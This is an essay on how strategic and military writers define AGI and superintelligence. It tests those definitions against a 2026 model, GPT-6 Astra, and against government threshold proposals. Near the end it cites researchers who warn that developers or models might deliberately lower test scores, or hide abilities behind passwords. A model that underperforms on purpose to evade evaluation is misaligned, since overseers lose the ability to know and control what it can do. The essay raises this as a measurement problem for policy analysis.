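Suppose an AI matched good professionals at twelve of twenty kinds of mental work and was poor at the other eight. Stokes, or Mitre and Predd, could call it AGI because it could do a "wide variety" of tasks, but it would fall well short of the Commission's "all cognitive domains" and METR's "vast majority". The same writers can also use more than one standard. Mitre and Predd define AGI by a wide variety of tasks, then in the next sentence describe AI that might match people in "nearly all economically and militarily significant domains", a much higher standard.

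Only half of these definitions include the ability to work alone, although several routes to an advantage depend on it. Hendrycks and colleagues imagined AI doing the work of a million researchers. If each AI researcher needed ten minutes of a person's attention a day, the project would need about 21,000 full-time supervisors. An AI that matched the best minds but needed constant checking could satisfy the Commission's definition without causing an intelligence explosion.

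None of the eight definitions requires the AI to do physical work. METR lists general-purpose robots among the things AGI might later lead to, so a country could have AGI in METR's sense but no useful robots. Davidson's argument about growth depends on robots, so anyone who combined it with METR's definition would expect the growth too early.

### An AI that only does AI research

An AI that did only AI research would be narrow in the usual sense, because it would work in one field. But Aschenbrenner, who calls that field narrow, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat such a system as the step that leads to superintelligence. On their account, a country could effectively win the race to general AI before it had built a general system.

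Writers disagree about whether a system that can automate AI research counts as general AI. METR expects that "pre-AGI" systems might automate much of AI research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a roundtable held in the US Capitol in September 2025, where one speaker defined AGI as a system able to "automate the process of automation". In a paper for the same event, Oliver Stephenson, who works on AI policy at the Federation, took a middle position, defining AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable mental work at a skilled level, including AI research.

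"Narrow" may be the wrong word for an AI that does AI research. The work involves reading papers, writing and repairing programs, planning experiments and judging whether the results mean anything, whereas skill at chess is useless for almost anything else. A system that did all this well could probably do research in other subjects that need only a computer. It might still be very bad at persuading a general or guessing how a Chinese official would interpret a troop movement.

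What counts as AGI starts to matter when a government bases a rule on the term. A treaty that banned AGI in METR's sense would permit a fully automated AI laboratory, at least until the laboratory built a more capable system. But Hendrycks and Khoja think such a laboratory should provoke sabotage.

The distinction between general and narrow AI may soon matter in practice. Alexandr Wang, a co-author of "Superintelligence Strategy" who now runs AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving." According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he thinks upcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities.

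### A general model with one skill locked away

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, a general model, on 3 September 2026. Given a goal, it writes software, fills in forms and updates spreadsheets largely by itself. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that, according to OpenAI, it is the first model to cross the "Critical" threshold in the company's safety framework. That means it can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and write working programs to exploit them with little human help. During testing, it found and used two such flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in Google's browser. OpenAI gives only a small group of vetted users access to the most dangerous functions.

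Some of those users may use Astra only for hacking, and for them it is a specialised tool. Other customers have an assistant that does many things but not hacking. A narrow system is usually both built for one field and limited to it, but OpenAI built Astra for general use and then decided who may use which abilities. OpenAI could lift the limits at any time, and a thief who copied the model could try to remove them, whereas AlphaFold has no hidden abilities to unlock.

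It is hard to tell from Astra or Claude Mythos Preview whether a cyber advantage needs general AI, because both are general models and nobody is known to have put comparable effort into a model built only for hacking. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, according to Khaama Press' *Nvidia Chief*. A specialised model might reach the same skill with far fewer, or it might never reach it, because breaking into an unfamiliar system requires understanding what the system is for.

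Reserving a function for selected users also works only until somebody publishes a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain to stop refusing requests. If the lag of three to seven months that The Cipher Brief gave for Chinese open models applied to hacking, an open model with Astra's September abilities would appear between December 2026 and April 2027. The lag might be longer for hacking, or the developers of open models might deliberately leave that skill out. But a state whose cyber advantage depended on a few companies' access rules shouldn't expect the advantage to last for years.

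### Who gets the credit for the weapon

The submarine detector in the OpenAI paper might contain only a small specialised program, or no AI at all, even if a general AI had invented it. Aschenbrenner would attribute the detector to superintelligence, while Gupta and Reddie could cite it as a success for specialised AI. They would disagree only about whether to trace the detector back to the AI that invented it.

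One way to settle this is to ask what would have happened without the general AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that a navy's engineers would need ten years to build the detector unaided, six with specialised programs and two with a general AI. Specialised programs could have saved four of the eight years that the general AI saves, so only the other four count as evidence that the navy needed general AI. Whether four years is decisive depends on how quickly the rival can make its submarines quieter and whether it soon has a general AI of its own.

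According to the Federation of American Scientists, participants at the September 2025 roundtable attributed the danger of biological weapons to faster research across the board rather than to any single tool. This view makes sense for a danger that could come from many directions, but it is less helpful to a minister with a fixed budget who must choose between a general AI laboratory and a sonar programme.

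It would be equally mistaken to count only the finished weapon, since that standard would also imply that the engineers who design missiles don't matter in war.

### GPT-6 Astra against the definitions

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at Astra's launch that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and noted that it no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes this exchange and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, declared that AGI had arrived, but his company makes the chips that run such models. OpenAI did not claim in its launch materials that AGI had arrived.

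Much of the dispute concerns ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI into game-like environments it has never seen, without instructions. People solve essentially all of them. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a setup that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7 percent on the standard version, which removes that memory after every move so that companies can be compared fairly. Rival developers have no access to the software behind the higher score, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

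An army would run Astra with whatever software worked best, so the higher score is a better guide to the capability its owner has. The lower score is better for measuring a lead between American and Chinese models, because that comparison needs equal conditions. None of the definitions in the table specifies whether to judge a model alone or with the software around it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, denies that the result proves AGI, because the test's environments are closed and follow fixed rules.

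Ordinary work is a better test for most of the definitions. Astra scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step workflows. Business Standard doesn't report how well trained office workers would do on either test, so the scores can't show whether Astra works at human level. But a system with these scores is unlikely to do nearly all professional work as well as an expert, and even less likely to finish projects that last for months.

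| Writer and term | Does Astra meet the definition? | What the writer expects from an AI that does |
|---|---|---|
| Mitre and Predd, "AGI" | Arguably | Perhaps a crippling first strike in cyberspace, or a gradual shift in power as armies adopt it |
| Stokes, "AGI" | Arguably | Gains wherever it does valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives |
| Frelinger and Mueller, "AGI" | Not unless it can improve itself | A long and uneven transition that a resilient country can survive |
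| Aschenbrenner, "AGI" | Probably not | Superintelligence soon afterwards, through automated research |
| METR, "AGI" | Probably not | No claim about an advantage between states |
| The Commission, "AGI" | No | Not specified |
| Amodei, "powerful AI" | No | Leverage over autocracies, perhaps only for a time |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, "superintelligence" | No | Dominance below the nuclear threshold, or a strategic monopoly |

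The Commission's definition is the easiest to show unmet if read strictly, because a system fails it if any person is better at even one task. Whether Amodei's has been met is less clear, though he wrote in June that powerful AI was still a year or two away. But Astra is already Super Intelligence under the definition in President Trump's September order.

### What the advantage claims then predict

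Frelinger and Mueller blame the race on a belief that, combined with a definition of AGI as loose as Mitre and Predd's, implies the United States may have won in September 2026. But there has been no public sign since then that Chinese missile submarines have become easier to find or that Russia has become less able to retaliate.

Such a person could reply that armed forces need years to adopt a new technology, as we would expect from Mitre's gradual shift and Stokes's argument about conversion. But if adoption takes years, being a few months ahead in building the model makes very little difference. Or he could reply that Astra isn't really AGI. That may well be right, but unless he fixed his definition in advance, he could say the same about every later model, and nothing could ever count against his view.

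The stricter definitions avoid this trouble but weaken the claim that general AI is necessary. Hacking is the Astra skill closest to military use. Under the Commission's, METR's or Amodei's definition, Astra's hacking reached a level that OpenAI calls Critical before AGI existed, so AGI was not necessary for it. Under the looser definitions, that level of hacking arrived together with AGI, which is consistent with the claim. Readers who agree about everything Astra can do may therefore disagree about whether its launch counts against the claim.

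Hendrycks and colleagues' account holds up better because it attaches importance to particular abilities rather than to AGI. Astra seems to have one of the three abilities they named, sophisticated cyberattack. If so, their account predicts a weapon that might badly hurt a rival without affecting its nuclear forces. This prediction is modest by the standards of this literature, and events could prove it wrong.

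Astra doesn't test the claims about superintelligence because nobody has achieved it, as CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* notes. CBS News cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that it will arrive in one to ten years, and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think it could come as soon as 2027. If it does, the gap between a loose definition of AGI and superintelligence is shorter than the time it takes to build a warship, and military planners can almost ignore it. If superintelligence takes ten years, a country could fight and lose a conventional war before it arrives.

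### Thresholds instead of a label

In a January 2026 paper, the Federation of American Scientists suggests that government agencies define advanced AI by thresholds that matter for policy instead of relying on the word "AGI". Examples include the ability to automate significant parts of research and development, to operate alone over long periods, and to contribute meaningfully to military or strategic decisions. Officials would pair each threshold with observable signs that a system was approaching it. The Federation presents this as an option for discussion and doesn't claim that the roughly 80 people at the roundtable endorsed it.

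The proposal is useful because a high mark on the law school admission test, an example from the roundtable, gives a defence official almost no idea whether a model could help find submarines. Several speakers also expected the important abilities to arrive unevenly, and a government with a list of thresholds can notice one ability without waiting for the others. A government that watched only for AGI in METR's sense might do nothing about an excellent hacking model because the model was bad at accountancy.

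The suggested thresholds are still loose, however. In 1991 American planners used a scheduling program called DART to help move forces to the Gulf, and it surely contributed to military decisions even though it was an ordinary narrow program. "Long periods" could mean an afternoon or a year, but only an AI that worked alone for the longer time might change the balance of power. Unless officials put numbers on these phrases, they will argue about "meaningfully" as they now argue about "general".

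Defining AI by its strategic effects can also make claims about those effects true by definition, as happened with definitions based on economic growth. Another speaker at the roundtable described AGI as "deception machines" that would surround governments with a lasting fog of war. If that is what AGI means, the claim that it will disrupt governments is circular. A third described it as "millions of programmers limited not by their speed or ability, but solely by compute", much like Mitre's example to the Senate. Neither description requires an AI that can do many kinds of work, so the speakers were using "general" to mean something closer to "powerful".

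Officials would also have to measure foreign models, which is hard. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that fears AI will cause human extinction, point out that developers or the models themselves might deliberately lower a model's test scores, and that developers can hide an ability behind a password. Nobody knows how to find the limit of what a given model can do. An American agency could therefore show that a Chinese system had crossed a threshold, but could rarely be sure that it had not.

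### Agreement without a definition

RAND researchers have tried to leave the definitions aside. According to *Framing the Challenge*, RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI wants common ground that "moves beyond definitional disagreements" to consider practical consequences. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs two things, each dependent on the other, to benefit from AI. One is a way for people to live with AI while keeping meaningful control over their lives. The other is a security arrangement that keeps rival states stable enough to build that way of living.

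Yuan's (2026) summary for Fudan University in Shanghai highlights the paper's point that the United States and China both want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". That phrase comes close to describing permanent lock-in from the loser's side. Two governments could share this aim without agreeing on what AGI is, since each would mind losing its independence to a narrow system just as much as to a general one. But neither could work out from the aim alone when to act. If Washington promised to halt any project that threatened China's independence, Beijing would want to know which projects those were, and the two sides would again be arguing about thresholds.

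### How much intelligence the advantage needs

Barnett and Scher use "superintelligence" for AI that substantially surpasses humanity "in all strategically relevant activities". This resembles the Federation's approach, but the word "all" makes it far more demanding. An AI that was superb at hacking but poor at logistics could not qualify, although a qualifying AI could be bad at activities with no strategic relevance, such as writing poetry.

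They think a US national project of the kind Aschenbrenner and Amodei have discussed is too dangerous to attempt, and they use the term to examine it. They list building advanced AI and converting it into a decisive advantage as separate challenges, and give examples of how the project could fail at each. Advanced AI might need more computing power than the United States owns, or automated research might bring smaller and smaller gains. Even with superintelligence, the project might not be able to prevent a second strike. Rivals might sabotage the decisive weapon before it was ready, or the actions needed to make the world safe might be too intrusive for voters to accept.

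One of their roughly 400 open research questions is how the project might achieve a decisive advantage with advanced AI. An answer would have to specify how capable the AI must be. Millions of copies of an AI as good as a competent engineer might be enough, or the task might need an AI better than any scientist. The definitions in this literature can't settle this because they compare AI with people, while the difficulty of a task like finding a submarine depends on the ocean and the submarine. The AI needed could be well below human level in every field but one.

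A decisive advantage could also require something that no level of intelligence can provide. For example, if a rival's submarines give off no signal that a sensor could distinguish from the noise of the sea, no AI will find them, however general it is.
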